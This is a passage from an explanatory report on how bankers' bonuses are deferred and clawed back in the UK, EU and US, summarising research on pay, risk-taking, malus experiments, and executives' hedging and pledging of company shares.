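The bonus's pay duration falls from 3 years to about 1.2. This is proportionally a larger drop than the cut in the deferral period from seven years to four, because the manager also receives more at the start and no longer waits three years for the first deferred part. If he earns the same bonus every year, his unvested total just after each award will settle at £1.17 million, compared with £3 million under the old rules.

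The new formula removes an odd feature of the old one. Under the £500,000 threshold, a manager whose bonus rose from £499,000 to £501,000 received about £99,000 less up front, because the bank had to defer 60% of the whole bonus instead of 40%. But under the new formula, the deferred share never quite reaches 60%, however large the bonus. On £1 million it is 46.8%, well below the level the FSB suggested for the most senior executives.

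Banks may also apply the new schedule to unvested bonuses from earlier years. This resembles the accelerated vesting at US companies in 2005 and could let researchers study again what executives do when existing awards vest early. But each bank chooses whether to apply the schedule to earlier bonuses, so a simple comparison between banks would be subject to selection bias.

Some of the changes make the rules stricter. Banks now have to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the reporting line when something goes wrong. They can also put more of the deferred part of a bonus into shares if they pay more of the up-front part in cash.

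### How long bad decisions take to surface

The PRA supported the four-year minimum with an analysis of how long bad outcomes take to come to light after a decision. About 70% of those in recent years came to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. One respondent to the consultation had proposed a three-year minimum, and another had sent data showing that many problems at selected firms appeared within that time. The PRA's figures are a good reason to reject three years, since more than a fifth of the cases surfaced in the fourth year.

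A four-year deferral looks less adequate, because some 30% of bad outcomes surface later than that, when a bonus may already have vested in full. Even when problems surface sooner, in many cases the bank has little left to cancel because the pay vests in parts. If a problem surfaces three and a half years after the award, the manager in the example has only £117,000 unvested, compared with £480,000 under the old rules.

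These comparisons slightly overstate the gap, because the detection period starts with the decision, while deferral starts with the award, usually after the end of the year in which the banker earned the bonus. A loan made in January may therefore have almost five years to go wrong before the last part of the bonus vests. However, the PRA's percentages are based on the number of cases, not the amount of money lost. If the largest losses take longest to appear, the share of losses by value that surface within four years could be well below 70%.

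The regulators accept that more problems may emerge after deferral ends, but argue that other rules adequately address this risk. They expect banks to freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under an investigation that could lead to a pay cut. An investigation that starts a month before the last part of the bonus vests would let the bank hold on to £117,000, but once that part has vested, nothing from that bonus is left to freeze.

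The bank can also cancel pay from other years. A manager who receives £1 million every year always has at least £702,000 unvested, so he could still lose a lot over a decision he made six years ago. But if he left more than four years ago, the bank may have nothing left to cancel.

Clawback still runs for at least seven years after the award for these senior managers, so the reform did not shorten the period in which they can lose the money. In years 4 to 7, however, they now hold all of it, so the bank would have to recover it from them, as McDonald's did from Easterbrook. A bank worried about this can still choose a longer deferral period, though it would have to compete for staff with banks that did not.

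The regulators also wanted the cut to bring UK rules closer to those of most other countries, and they hoped it would reverse a shift from bonuses to salaries, which banks can't easily reduce after a bad decision. The second aim fits the model of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which rising salaries are a sign that the minimum delay is too long. But bonuses would have to grow a lot to make up for the shorter wait. The manager in the example would need about £2.2 million a year, instead of £1 million, to have as much unvested pay as under the old rules.

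### Longer waits in the European Union

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive, whose bonus rules were last changed substantially in 2019, requires banks to defer at least 40% of a material risk taker's bonus, or 60% if the bonus is particularly large, for at least four to five years. The minimum is five years for senior management at significant banks. The deferred part may vest no faster than in equal yearly instalments, and the whole bonus must be subject to malus or clawback. Smaller banks and employees with small bonuses can be exempt.

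A senior manager at a large EU bank who received the equivalent of £1 million would normally have £600,000 deferred, vesting at £120,000 a year for five years. After three years, the manager would still have £240,000 unvested, about twice as much as a UK counterpart. Before the reform, the UK manager would have had twice as much unvested as the EU manager.

The EU may now follow the UK in easing bankers' pay rules. On 17 July 2026 the European Commission published a report on the banking sector's competitiveness (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s Report On Banking Competitiveness*). Its proposals include lighter pay requirements for material risk takers, but it mostly identifies problems without setting out how to solve them, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Unveils Reform Agenda For EU Bank Competitiveness*. The Commission planned to consult governments, regulators and banks before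 proposing laws in the first quarter of 2027 (ECO, *As 10 medidas de Bruxelas para a banca europeia*, 2026), so the existing deferral periods still applied in late 2026.

### Section 956 and the rule that six agencies could not finish

Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act required six US agencies to jointly ban bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The agencies had nine months from July 2010 to do so, as bankregblog notes in *The third attempt at section 956*. They proposed a rule in 2011 and a revised one in 2016, according to the SEC's *Incentive-Based Compensation Arrangements* (2016), but never adopted either.

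The 2016 proposal was close to the UK's current rules. Executives at the largest banks would have had to wait at least four years for 60% of their incentive pay, and those at the next tier three years for 50%, according to Guerdon Associates' *US slowly moves to comply with international banker incentives*. Some of the agencies revived the proposal in May 2024. The law firm Skadden (2024) reports that this version would have allowed clawback for at least seven years after vesting from senior executives or significant risk takers whose misconduct seriously harmed the institution. The UK counts its seven years from the award, so the US period could have lasted longer.

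The Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join the 2024 proposal. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said he first wanted to understand what problem the rule would solve. Any one of the six agencies can block the rule because all of them have to act together. The proposal never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to a memo from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2025). The FDIC withdrew its staff's authority to publish it in March 2025. The rule moved to the agencies' long-term agenda later that year, according to *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025). There was still no final rule more than fifteen years after the deadline.

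US banks defer bonuses even without a rule requiring it. By 2011, senior executives at the large banks that the Federal Reserve reviewed had on average more than 60% of their incentive pay deferred, under guidance from supervisors. Guidance gives banks more freedom than a rule would to decide how long employees wait for deferred pay and what causes them to forfeit it.

### After the bank failures of 2023

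Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after managing the risk of rising interest rates badly. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who led the review of its failure, found that senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measures of risk. Newsmax's *Bill Targets Bonuses of Executives at Failed Banks* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Greg Becker, had received nearly $40 million since 2019, and that a trust he owned sold $3.6 million of shares days before the bank disclosed the loss that set off the run. Longer deferral would have left more of his pay in shares that the failure made worthless, but only clawback could have recovered money from shares he had already sold.

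The failures led Congress to consider letting regulators claw back the pay of failed banks' executives. A bill to do so passed the Senate Banking Committee by 21 votes to 2, according to Senator Jack Reed's *Bipartisan Bill Allowing Failed Bank Executives’ Pay to be Clawed Back*, but never became law. In March 2026, fourteen senators reintroduced a different bill, the Failed Bank Executives Clawback Act, as ABA Banking Journal's *Senators reintroduce bill to ‘claw back’ bank executive pay* (2026) reports.

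The 2026 bill would require the FDIC to recover all or part of what executives received in the three years before a bank with at least $10 billion in assets failed. It covers salaries, time-vested shares and profits from trading securities as well as bonuses, according to Orrick's *Senators reintroduce bipartisan bill to hold executives of failed banks financially accountable* (2026). Because it covers salaries, it would close the gap that Hoffmann and his co-authors identified. But three years is a short period. If the PRA's detection figures are representative, the pay of an executive who made a disastrous decision and soon left could often fall outside that period by the time the bank failed.

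Coleman (2026), in *Bipartisan Group Of Senators Re-introduces Banker 'Clawback' Legislation*, objects that the bill could discourage good candidates and make it hard for a troubled bank to hire new managers. This concern is serious for a bank close to failure, because a chief executive hired to rescue it could lose his salary over loans his predecessor made unless the FDIC chose to spare him. Coleman adds that some banks fail because their assets deteriorate over years in ways nobody could reasonably have predicted. That is a better argument for sparing particular executives than for letting all of them keep their pay. The bill had not become law by late 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

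## What the bank rules did to pay and risk-taking

Regulators wanted deferral to make bankers more careful, but researchers know more about its effect on pay than on risk, because banks report pay every year while a bad risk may take years to surface. Regulators also changed many other bank rules in the same period, which makes the effect of deferral on risk harder to isolate. The main study of risk is about the UK's 2010 Remuneration Code.

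### Risk at UK banks after 2010

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared UK banks with other UK companies before and after the Code. They used two measures of systemic risk: how much extra strain a company in trouble puts on the financial system, and how badly the company suffers when the system is in trouble. Both measures rose after 2010 at banks and other companies, but they rose less at banks, so the Code appears to have limited the increase in risk.

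Chicago Booth Review's *Does Limiting Bankers' Pay Work?* (2016) reports that an earlier version of the study used data on 2,470 executives at 532 UK companies from 2006 to 2012. The financial crisis fell in the middle of that period. If banks' measured risk was still unusually high when the Code took effect, it had less room to rise than other companies' risk, regardless of any change in bonuses.

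Comparing banks with companies outside banking also mixes the Code's effects with those of other changes that affected banks at the time. The new international Basel III rules raised banks' capital requirements and introduced liquidity standards. *The taxation of bonuses and its effect on executive compensation and risk‐taking* describes a UK tax on bonuses at some financial institutions just after the crisis.

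*Deregulating Banker Pay* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kleymenova and Tuna's effect on systemic risk does not hold when they compare UK banks with EU or US banks, which seem a better comparison. The Code may still have worked. The EU adopted similar pay rules in 2010, so EU banks would look much like UK banks even if the rules reduced risk. US banks faced new stress tests from 2011, which may have made them safer too. But without a clear difference from foreign banks, it is hard to separate the effect of pay rules from that of bank regulation in general.

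Unforced CEO turnover was also higher at UK banks than at other UK companies. In the earlier version, it was higher than at US banks too, and Kleymenova and Tuna saw this as a loss of specialized talent. The higher turnover is surprising because unvested pay usually discourages executives from leaving, as the US companies that accelerated vesting found. New employers may have replaced the bonuses that these CEOs forfeited. Or CEOs who had led banks through the crisis may have been leaving under quiet pressure, which a study would record as an unforced departure.

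Shareholders seem to have welcomed the Code. Chicago Booth Review reports that shares in the affected UK institutions rose 5% in the three days around its announcement. If shareholders had already chosen the deferral that suited them, as Hoffmann and colleagues assume, a rule that restricted their choice should have lowered the price. Investors may have thought that banks paid bonuses too early because none wanted to be the first to make staff wait. But three days of share prices are weak evidence, since other news can move bank shares as much.

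### Pay after the longer deferral of 2016

In 2016 the UK lengthened deferral periods to seven years for senior managers and five years for some other senior staff, but kept them at three years for most of their colleagues. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, used this difference to compare staff with longer and unchanged deferral periods within the same banks, so that a good year for a bank would affect both groups.

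The data are pay records for material risk takers at six large UK banks from 2014 to 2019. They contain no names, so the researchers matched people from year to year by job title, department, location and similar details, and could follow about 60% of them. The deferral analysis uses five of the banks and the years 2014 to 2017. The table covers the 778 people they could follow through all four years.

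| | Deferral raised to five years | Deferral raised to seven years | Unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 267 | 31 | 480 |
| Average total pay in 2015 | £907,000 | £1,444,000 | £825,000 |
| Average growth in total pay, 2015 to 2016 | 8.3% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Share of bonus deferred, 2015 and 2016 | 54%, then 52% | 70%, then 64% | 53%, then 52% |
| Share deferred beyond the legal minimum, 2015 and 2016 | 3.8%, then 1.6% | 12.8%, then 6.9% | 4.5%, then 3.5% |

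In a regression that uses a larger sample and adjusts for lasting differences between individuals, total pay rose about 3% more for affected staff than for others. This is roughly £30,000 a year for an affected banker with average pay.

Staff who moved to five-year deferral received an estimated 3.7% more, which seems to be more than the wait alone would justify. Sakalauskaite and Harris assume that bankers discount future money at 4% a year. At that rate, spreading a payment over five yearly instalments instead of three lowers its value by about 3.5%. (They describe this as the cost of moving to seven years, but the arithmetic fits five.) Banks deferred only about half of each bonus, and the bonus was about half of total pay, so the loss comes to just under 1% of total pay. Even a banker who discounts at 10% would lose less than 2%. Banks may have been compensating staff for the greater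 risk of losing deferred pay through malus or a fall in the share price, or something other than deferral may have raised their pay.

Promotion is one possible explanation, because the records don't show who was promoted, and people who moved into senior posts in 2016 would have received both a raise and a longer deferral period. As a check, Sakalauskaite and Harris looked at increases in fixed pay across the staff. In 2016, 75% of people received one, slightly fewer than the year before, but the average increase was 15%, up from 10%. They suggest that deferral could explain the larger raises. But the check combines affected and unaffected staff, so we can't tell from it whether the affected staff were promoted more often.

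The Senior Managers Regime, which made named individuals accountable for specific parts of a bank, also started in 2016, and senior managers may have demanded more pay in return. But the regime covered only those with seven-year deferral, and pay also rose faster for the five-year group. The seven-year group shows no significant extra rise in the main regression. This is partly because the researchers replaced extreme pay figures with less extreme ones, which affects the highest earners most.

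The result also depends on the comparison group. The researchers counted people with a five-year deferral in 2016 as affected even if their earlier deferral period was missing from the records. Among people known to have had a three-year deferral in 2014, those who moved to five years gained only about 1% more than those who stayed on three, a statistically insignificant difference. But they gained almost 6% more than people who had a five-year deferral all along and probably held similar posts. Some compensation for longer deferral seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

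### How banks softened the rule

Banks had been deferring slightly more of their senior staff's bonuses than the law required. When the waiting period lengthened, they cut this extra deferral by nearly half. The exact size of the cut is uncertain because each person's legal minimum had to be guessed, at 60% for anyone with more than 60% deferred and 40% for everyone else.

The cut in the deferred share offset only a small part of the effect of the longer wait. Suppose a senior manager receives a £1 million bonus, and his bank used to defer £700,000 of it in equal parts over five years. The deferred part took three years to vest on average, so the bonus had a pay duration of 0.7 × 3, or 2.1 years. Under the 2016 rules, the bank defers £640,000, which vests in years 3 to 7, after five years on average. The pay duration rises to 0.64 × 5, or 3.2 years. If the bank had kept deferring £700,000,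 it would have risen to 3.5 years.

Banks did not respond by shifting pay from bonuses to salaries. The ratio of bonus to fixed pay did fall in 2016, but by about five percentage points among both affected and unaffected staff. Some results lost statistical significance when Sakalauskaite and Harris dropped one bank at a time, perhaps because some banks raised pay while others reduced extra deferral. The study did not measure whether staff took less risk.

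### The bonus cap did something different

The EU and the UK also capped bonuses from 2014. A material risk taker's bonus could not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay with shareholder approval. The cap cannot explain the 2016 pay differences between the two groups, because it applied to both. It also came too late to affect the 2006–12 data on the Remuneration Code.

The cap seems to have caused the shift from bonuses to fixed pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that only about 4% of their records showed a bonus above 175% of fixed pay, close to the upper limit. The following year, fixed pay for these people grew about 5% more than for colleagues with somewhat smaller bonuses, but their total pay growth did not differ significantly. Most of the increase came as role-based allowances, fixed payments that banks introduced after the cap. Banks cannot cancel these allowances when a decision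 turns out badly, so the cap reduced the amount of pay exposed to malus.

This weakens the regulators' argument that the shorter deferral periods of October 2025 would bring pay back into bonuses. If the cap caused most of the shift away from bonuses, abolishing it should already have reversed much of that shift.

The UK abolished the cap in October 2023. De Angelis and colleagues compared UK banks with EU banks, which still had a cap. Over 2024 and 2025, variable pay for top managers at UK banks rose by about 32% relative to their EU peers, fixed pay fell by about 15%, and total pay rose by about 19%. Barclays raised the maximum variable pay of its executive directors from 233% to 800% of base salary and nearly halved their fixed pay, according to ISS Governance's *UK Bankers Remuneration Rules Update* (2025).

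The old deferral rules stayed in force for most of these two years, so the change is a rough test of how larger bonuses affect risk-taking when deferral is long. De Angelis and his co-authors found little sign that large losses became more likely. The cost of insuring against a bank's default did not clearly rise, although it may have begun to drift upwards in early 2025. But the banks borrowed more, and their share prices became more sensitive to the overall stock market. This sensitivity, called beta, rose by about 0.3 after the government announced its plan in 2022 and by 0.2 after the final decision in 2023. The 2022 announcement came during turmoil in UK financial markets, so the 2023 figure is more reliable.

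Malus works poorly against a rise in beta, because when the whole market falls, every bank loses money and a board has little reason to blame a particular executive. Long deferral still exposes the executive to the lower share price, but it did not prevent the rise in beta.

The cap also seems to have led more CEOs to leave poorly performing banks, while higher fixed pay was enough to keep most other executives (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2018). Losing a CEO who has performed badly may help a bank, so it is a mistake to count every departure after a pay rule as lost talent.

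### CEO pay in 36 countries

The broadest evidence from outside the UK covers the whole set of FSB standards, of which deferral is only one part. *How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation* (Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues, 2018) examines whether banks changed how they pay their CEOs, using data on 173 banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014. About three quarters of the banks were headquartered in the EU or in an FSB member country, and the researchers treated these as subject to the standards from 2011. The rest were the comparison group.

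In one study, the variable share of CEOs' pay at commercial banks under the standards became less closely tied to the bank's return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' funds). Before 2011, a return ten percentage points higher went with a variable share about 6.7 percentage points higher, compared with about 3.7 points afterwards, so CEOs gained less from a good year.

The standards may not have caused this change, because the link also weakened at commercial banks they did not cover. The estimated drop at those banks was larger, though much less precise. Cerasi and colleagues suggest that these banks copied their regulated rivals, but it is at least as likely that banks everywhere were rethinking CEO bonuses after the crisis.

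The finding on risk is stronger. After 2011, CEOs of regulated banks with volatile share prices received a smaller proportion of their pay in variable form. The effect was largest at investment banks, and there was no significant change at unregulated banks. A test that treated 2008 as the start of the standards showed no similar shift, which makes a simple reaction to the crisis a less likely explanation. The change was also greater at banks with no chief risk officer on the board, which presumably had more room to improve.

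This is evidence that boards took risk into account when they set bonuses, but it isn't much evidence about deferral or malus, because the researchers counted pay in the year the bank awarded it and ignored what happened to it later. A bonus that the bank cancelled three years afterwards would look the same in their data as one it paid in full. They also found no particular effect of the standards on CEO turnover, which is another reason to doubt that deferral drove CEOs out of UK banks.

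Studies of US banks before the crisis address more directly whether a longer incentive horizon makes a bank safer, but their findings conflict. De Angelis and colleagues cite Kolasinski and Yang (2018), who found that financial institutions whose CEOs could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages and a higher probability of financial distress. They also cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), who found no evidence that banks with better-aligned CEOs performed better in the crisis. No rule dictated these contracts, so a bank that wanted to take risks might have chosen both a short vesting period and a bold CEO.

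### Malus in the laboratory

An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides who faces malus. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, asked participants to choose one of six assets with different risks and returns. Participants first invested a hypothetical inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then chose as investment managers at an imaginary bank and could earn a real cash bonus.

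The researchers randomly assigned participants to three bonus schemes. One group received a bonus proportional to any positive return and lost nothing if the return was negative. A second group received the same bonus, but capped. A third received the proportional bonus only if the asset also avoided a loss in the next period, which is a simple form of malus.

An invented example shows why the scheme matters. A safe asset returns 4% in every period. A risky one returns either 14% or −12%, with equal chances, so it averages 1%. The bonus is £1 for each percentage point of return, capped at £6. The table gives the average bonus from each asset, first without a performance target and then with no bonus unless the return exceeds 10%.

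| Scheme | Safe asset | Risky asset | Safe asset with target | Risky asset with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £4.00 | £7.00 | £0 | £7.00 |
| Capped | £4.00 | £3.00 | £0 | £3.00 |
| Malus | £4.00 | £3.50 | £0 | £3.50 |

Without a target, the proportional scheme rewards choosing the risky asset, which is the worse investment, because the bank bears the losses. Malus reverses this because the risky asset has to do well twice before it earns a bonus. With the target, the safe asset never earns a bonus, so the risky one is the better choice under every scheme.

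Participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Under the proportional scheme, they took more risk than with their own inheritance. People under the cap or malus were less likely to choose high-risk assets than those under the proportional scheme. When the bonus depended on a high target, all three groups moved towards high-risk assets, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant, as the researchers explain in a blog post, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*

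Malus did not seem to reduce effort. In another task, participants could uncover up to 24 more assets by solving five-digit sums, one for each correct answer. According to a poster by Harris and colleagues, 6.8% of participants attempted no sums under malus, compared with 8.8% under the proportional scheme and 19.3% under the cap. A cap limits what people can earn from a better asset, but malus still rewards them for finding one that will last.

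### Competing with colleagues

Banks often judge employees against their peers, which can work like a performance target. If only those who beat the average receive a bonus and everyone else picks the safe asset, an employee who also picks it matches their 4% return and gets no bonus. An employee who picks the risky asset beats them half the time, and otherwise gets no bonus however large the shortfall.

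Harris, Tanaka and Soane (2020) tested the effects of malus and a bonus cap on risk-taking with 253 participants in *Does Bonus Cap Curb Risk Taking?* Participants took more risk when their bonus depended on how they performed relative to their peers. Malus and the cap both reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended only on participants' own results, but the effect was significantly weaker when bonuses depended on relative performance.

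Participants who competed took less risk when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. This condition resembles the FSB's standard on business lines that do badly. It gives a trader some reason to care about losses even when he is trying to outperform a colleague, but it may do little in a large division, where one person's choices hardly affect the total.

### What students can show about bankers

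The participants in the 2020 experiment were university students, as a Reuters report by Huw Jones notes, and the sums at stake in the 2018 experiment were small. People who choose banking may enjoy risk more than the average student, and a bonus of several hundred thousand pounds may change behaviour more than a few pounds would. The experiments therefore can't show how much malus reduces risk at a real bank.

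The student experiments are more useful for understanding how parts of a pay contract interact. The effect of a high target does not depend on the subjects being students. If the target is so high that a safe investment can't earn a bonus, malus gives a banker no reason to choose that investment. A regulator who checks only the deferral period and the malus clause could therefore approve a contract that still rewards gambling.

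Malus also works better in the laboratory than in practice. The next period comes almost immediately, so impatience hardly matters, and participants cannot move to another employer who will replace the lost bonus. The rule also cancels the bonus automatically after a loss, whereas a real board may hesitate for years, as Wells Fargo's did.

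## Hedging and pledging by executives

Deferred shares lengthen an executive's incentive horizon only if he bears the loss when their price falls. He can pass that loss to an investment bank by hedging, while still holding the shares. Pledging them as security for a personal loan gives him cash but normally leaves the loss with him. Insiders at hundreds of US companies have hedged, often before the share price did badly, but most of the shares they hedged seem to have vested already.

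### Keeping the shares without the loss

The best-known hedge is the zero-cost collar. Suppose an executive holds shares trading at $50. He buys the right to sell them at $45 (a put option) and sells a bank the right to buy them from him at $55 (a call option). If the two options are worth the same, he pays nothing up front. If he wants a floor above $45, the put costs more, so he has to accept a ceiling below $55 to pay for it, as GlobalCapital's *Introduction To Collar Analytics* explains.

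| Later share price | Gain or loss without the collar | Gain or loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$3.0 million | −$0.5 million |
| $45 | −$0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| $55 | +$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| $80 | +$3.0 million | +$0.5 million |

If these shares vest in three years and the collar lasts as long, deferral no longer ties him to the company's long-run performance, because he will have between $4.5 million and $5.5 million however the company does.

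The collar encourages large hidden risks more than small sacrifices of long-term value. A spending cut that lowers the later price by $3 takes it to $47, which is above the floor, so the executive bears the whole loss. But a bet with an 80% chance of lifting the price to $55 and a 20% chance of sinking it to $20 costs shareholders an average of $2 a share. The executive would lose an average of $200,000 on that bet without the collar, but gains an average of $300,000 with it.

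An equity swap removes an executive's gains from the shares as well as the losses. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2009), in *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments*, describe an early swap that Bankers Trust arranged in 1994 for Lorne Weil, the chief executive of Autotote. It covered 500,000 shares worth $13.4 million. For five years, the bank would pay him interest, receive any gain in the share price and bear any loss. The price then fell by 20%, which would have cost him about $2.7 million without the swap. Swaps became less popular after 1997, when a change in US tax law treated them as sales, with tax due immediately. Collars avoid this if the gap between floor and ceiling is wide enough.

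A prepaid variable forward combines a collar with a cash advance. The executive promises to deliver shares in, say, three years, and the bank typically pays him 80% to 90% of their current value immediately. The number of shares he must deliver depends on the price at the end. He might receive $4.25 million now on 100,000 shares priced at $50, with a floor of $50 and a ceiling of $65. If the price ends at $20, he hands over all the shares, by then worth $2 million, and keeps the cash. If it ends at $62.50, he hands over 80,000 shares worth $5 million and keeps the other 20,000.

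The former AIG chief Maurice Greenberg entered into a forward contract on 4.42 million AIG shares in November 2005, when they traded at about $67. The price had fallen 97% by the time he settled the contract in 2008. Bettis and his co-authors calculate that he came out more than $230 million ahead. They offer this as a possible case of opportunism, but Greenberg had stepped down months before he signed the contract, so it can't have changed how he ran the company.

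Executives can also pool their shares with those of insiders at other companies in an exchange fund. Each receives a stake in the whole portfolio, usually for up to seven years.

These contracts can let executives postpone the tax they would owe on a sale, although swaps have not done so since 1997. Executives also generally keep their votes, and with a collar or forward they usually keep their dividends too. They may also hedge to avoid having most of their wealth in a single company. A less respectable reason is that investors are less likely to notice a hedge than a sale.

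### What happened after insiders hedged

Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001), in *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, studied 85 collars at 65 companies from 1996 to 1998. Collars and swaps typically involved high-ranking insiders and cut their effective ownership by about 25%. The companies' shares did not perform significantly worse than expected afterwards.

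Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung (2007), in *An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions*, examined 203 forwards at 100 companies from 1996 to 2004. The average forward covered about $22 million of shares, or 30% of the insider's wealth in the company. Insiders tended to sign after strong performance and before earnings and share returns weakened. However, Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy report that the later returns were significantly negative against one market index but not against the other benchmarks.

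Their 2009 draft has a much larger sample of 2,010 hedges by 1,181 insiders at 911 companies from 1996 to 2006. The table shows average returns relative to companies of similar size in the same industry.

| Contract | Share of holdings hedged | Return in the year before | Return in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 31% | +40% | −22% |
| Forward | 28% | +17% | −8% |
| Swap | 33% | +25% | Negative, but not significant on every benchmark |
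| Exchange fund | 9% | +37% | +11% |

Shares contributed to exchange funds went on doing well after a similar rise, so the falls after collars and forwards were probably not just reversals of prices that had risen 40% faster than their peers. Insiders can't easily time a contribution to an exchange fund, because the fund may take months to assemble. This suggests that some insiders used collars and forwards because they expected bad news. Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy (2015) also concluded in *Why Do Insiders Hedge Their Ownership?*, the published version of the study, that the evidence on collars and forwards fits strategic timing better than more innocent explanations.

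Weaker incentives could also explain the pattern in the table. An executive who has shed the risk on a third of his shares may run the company less carefully, which may cause the price to fall. Exchange funds cover only 9% of holdings, so they should weaken incentives less, which would also explain why no decline followed them. Some evidence in the draft helps to separate the two explanations. Companies whose insiders used collars were more likely to restate their accounts in the following year, and in many cases the error was probably already in the accounts when the insider hedged. This suggests that insiders knew of a problem, more than that they caused one after hedging.

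The 22% decline also overstates how much collars differ from ordinary insider sales, which are often followed by poor returns too. When the researchers compared these companies with similar ones where insiders had made equally large sales, the shortfall was only 8%.

### Hedging shares that have already vested

These studies do not show that insiders undid deferral, because they compare each hedge with the insider's total holdings, which include vested shares that an executive can already sell. Collaring vested shares affects his incentives much as selling them would. In the earlier model, w rises, but the unvested shares still expose him to later damage.

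Suppose an executive has 50,000 vested shares and 50,000 unvested ones. A swap on 50,000 shares leaves him exposed to the price of the other 50,000, as if he had sold all his vested shares. A swap on 80,000 would leave him exposed to only 20,000, although the company thinks it has tied him to 50,000. Hedging therefore defeats deferral only when he hedges more shares than have vested. Insiders' hedges covered about 30% of their holdings on average, so most insiders probably hedged far fewer shares than had vested.

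Forwards are especially hard to use on unvested shares because the executive has to pledge the shares to the bank, which the terms of share grants often forbid. Fabisik (2019), in *Why do U.S. CEOs pledge their own company's stock?*, found that in 92% of cases at the larger companies in her sample, the CEO had enough unrestricted shares to account for everything pledged.

Hedging vested shares does undermine rules that require executives to own a minimum amount of stock. Fabisik found that 83% of S&P 1500 companies had such a rule in 2018. An executive who hedges with a collar can meet the requirement while bearing little of the risk it was meant to impose.

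Executives can also offset new awards without derivatives, by selling shares they already own. Ofek and Yermack (2000) found that managers tended to do this after option grants. But *Trading Away Incentives* (Colonnello, Curatola and Xia, 2022), which used data on top US executives from 1992 to 2020, found that executives let option awards add to their ownership.

### Borrowing against shares

An executive who needs $3 million could sell 60,000 of his 100,000 shares at $50, ignoring tax, but only 40,000 shares would then tie his wealth to the company. If he instead borrows the $3 million against all 100,000 shares, he keeps the whole stake. If the price falls, he loses as much as he would have without the loan, and he still owes the $3 million. With a non-recourse loan, however, the lender can take the shares but nothing else. He could then give up the shares and keep the $3 million, which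 limits his loss to $2 million.

The danger is a margin call, a demand from the lender for more security. If the shares must always be worth at least 120% of the loan, he receives a margin call when they drop below $3.6 million, or $36 each, a fall of 28%. He then has to repay part of the loan or put up other assets. If he can't, the lender may sell his shares, which leaves him with nothing to gain from a later recovery.

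A pledge can shorten an executive's incentive horizon even though he sells nothing at first. Like the manager in Stein's model who fears a takeover, he has reason to prop up the share price now, because he could lose shares he meant to keep for years if the price fell temporarily.

Fabisik identified 528 CEOs at 501 US companies who had pledged shares between 2007 and 2016. They came from 7.6% of listed companies and had pledged 38% of their shares on average. The average loan was about $65 million, but the median was only $4.9 million, so a few very large loans raise the average considerably.

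She sorted the pledges by purpose. About 90.5% raised cash without changing the CEO's stake, 6% funded purchases of more shares, and 3.5% were paired with a hedge. The 90.5% figure is uncertain because it includes every pledge that did not meet her tests for the other two groups. With looser tests, the share of CEOs who borrowed to buy more stock rises to as much as 27%, but raising cash remains the main purpose in every version.

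About a third of the pledging CEOs were founders. For a CEO with otherwise average characteristics, the likelihood of pledging was 13.9% for a founder and 2.8% for a non-founder. Founders have good reason to want cash without giving up votes. Pledging was also more common where the share price had risen a lot during the CEO's tenure, which is consistent with CEOs wanting to defer tax.

Share prices did not generally fall after these CEOs pledged, and the companies beat the market by about 6% over the following year. Fabisik also found no later decline in the 15 cases that involved a new forward contract, but that sample is too small to overturn the studies of hedging.

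### Whether pledging harms shareholders

Dou, Masulis and Zein (2019) studied pledging in Taiwan in *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral*. About half of Taiwan's listed companies had insiders who pledged shares at some point between 2003 and 2013. A 2011 law removed the voting rights from any shares an insider pledged beyond half of their holding. At companies where this threatened insiders' control, insiders reduced the pledged proportion of their shares by 24 percentage points by the end of 2012.

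When the law passed, shares in those companies gained up to 2.5 percentage points over three days, relative to similar companies. Their market value relative to assets later rose by up to 9.6%. But the law gave insiders a choice between pledging less and losing votes. Outside shareholders might have welcomed either outcome, so the three-day gain may partly reflect weaker control by insiders.

The 2008 financial crisis provided a test of forced sales. Dou et al. selected companies whose large shareholders had pledged heavily and then reduced their stakes during the crisis. Shares in these companies fell 21.6 percentage points further than shares in similar companies without pledges. This probably overstates the harm, because some insiders may have sold for the same reasons the price was falling. Fabisik did not select companies this way for her US estimate. She found that returns from May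 to October 2008 were 2.9 percentage points lower when a CEO had pledged 13.9 percentage points more of his shares.

The chief executive of Chesapeake Energy had to sell $569 million of shares to meet margin calls in 2008, around the time the share price fell 40%. Nima Ghamsari, co-founder of the lending platform Blend, had borrowed mostly to buy more shares before the company went public in 2021. He began disclosing sales of pledged shares in late 2022, when the price was 94% below its starting level, according to Fortune (2024).

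In Taiwan, pledging was also associated with lower research and capital spending, as expected if insiders fear a margin call. Fabisik found no such change at US companies during industry downturns. The difference may come from who pledges. In Taiwan, the cuts were concentrated at companies whose controlling shareholders had pledged and could lose control in a forced sale. Pan and Qian (2024), in *Firm financing through insider stock pledges*, argue that local market conditions may explain the harm found in Taiwan and the US, and that mainland China needs separate study.

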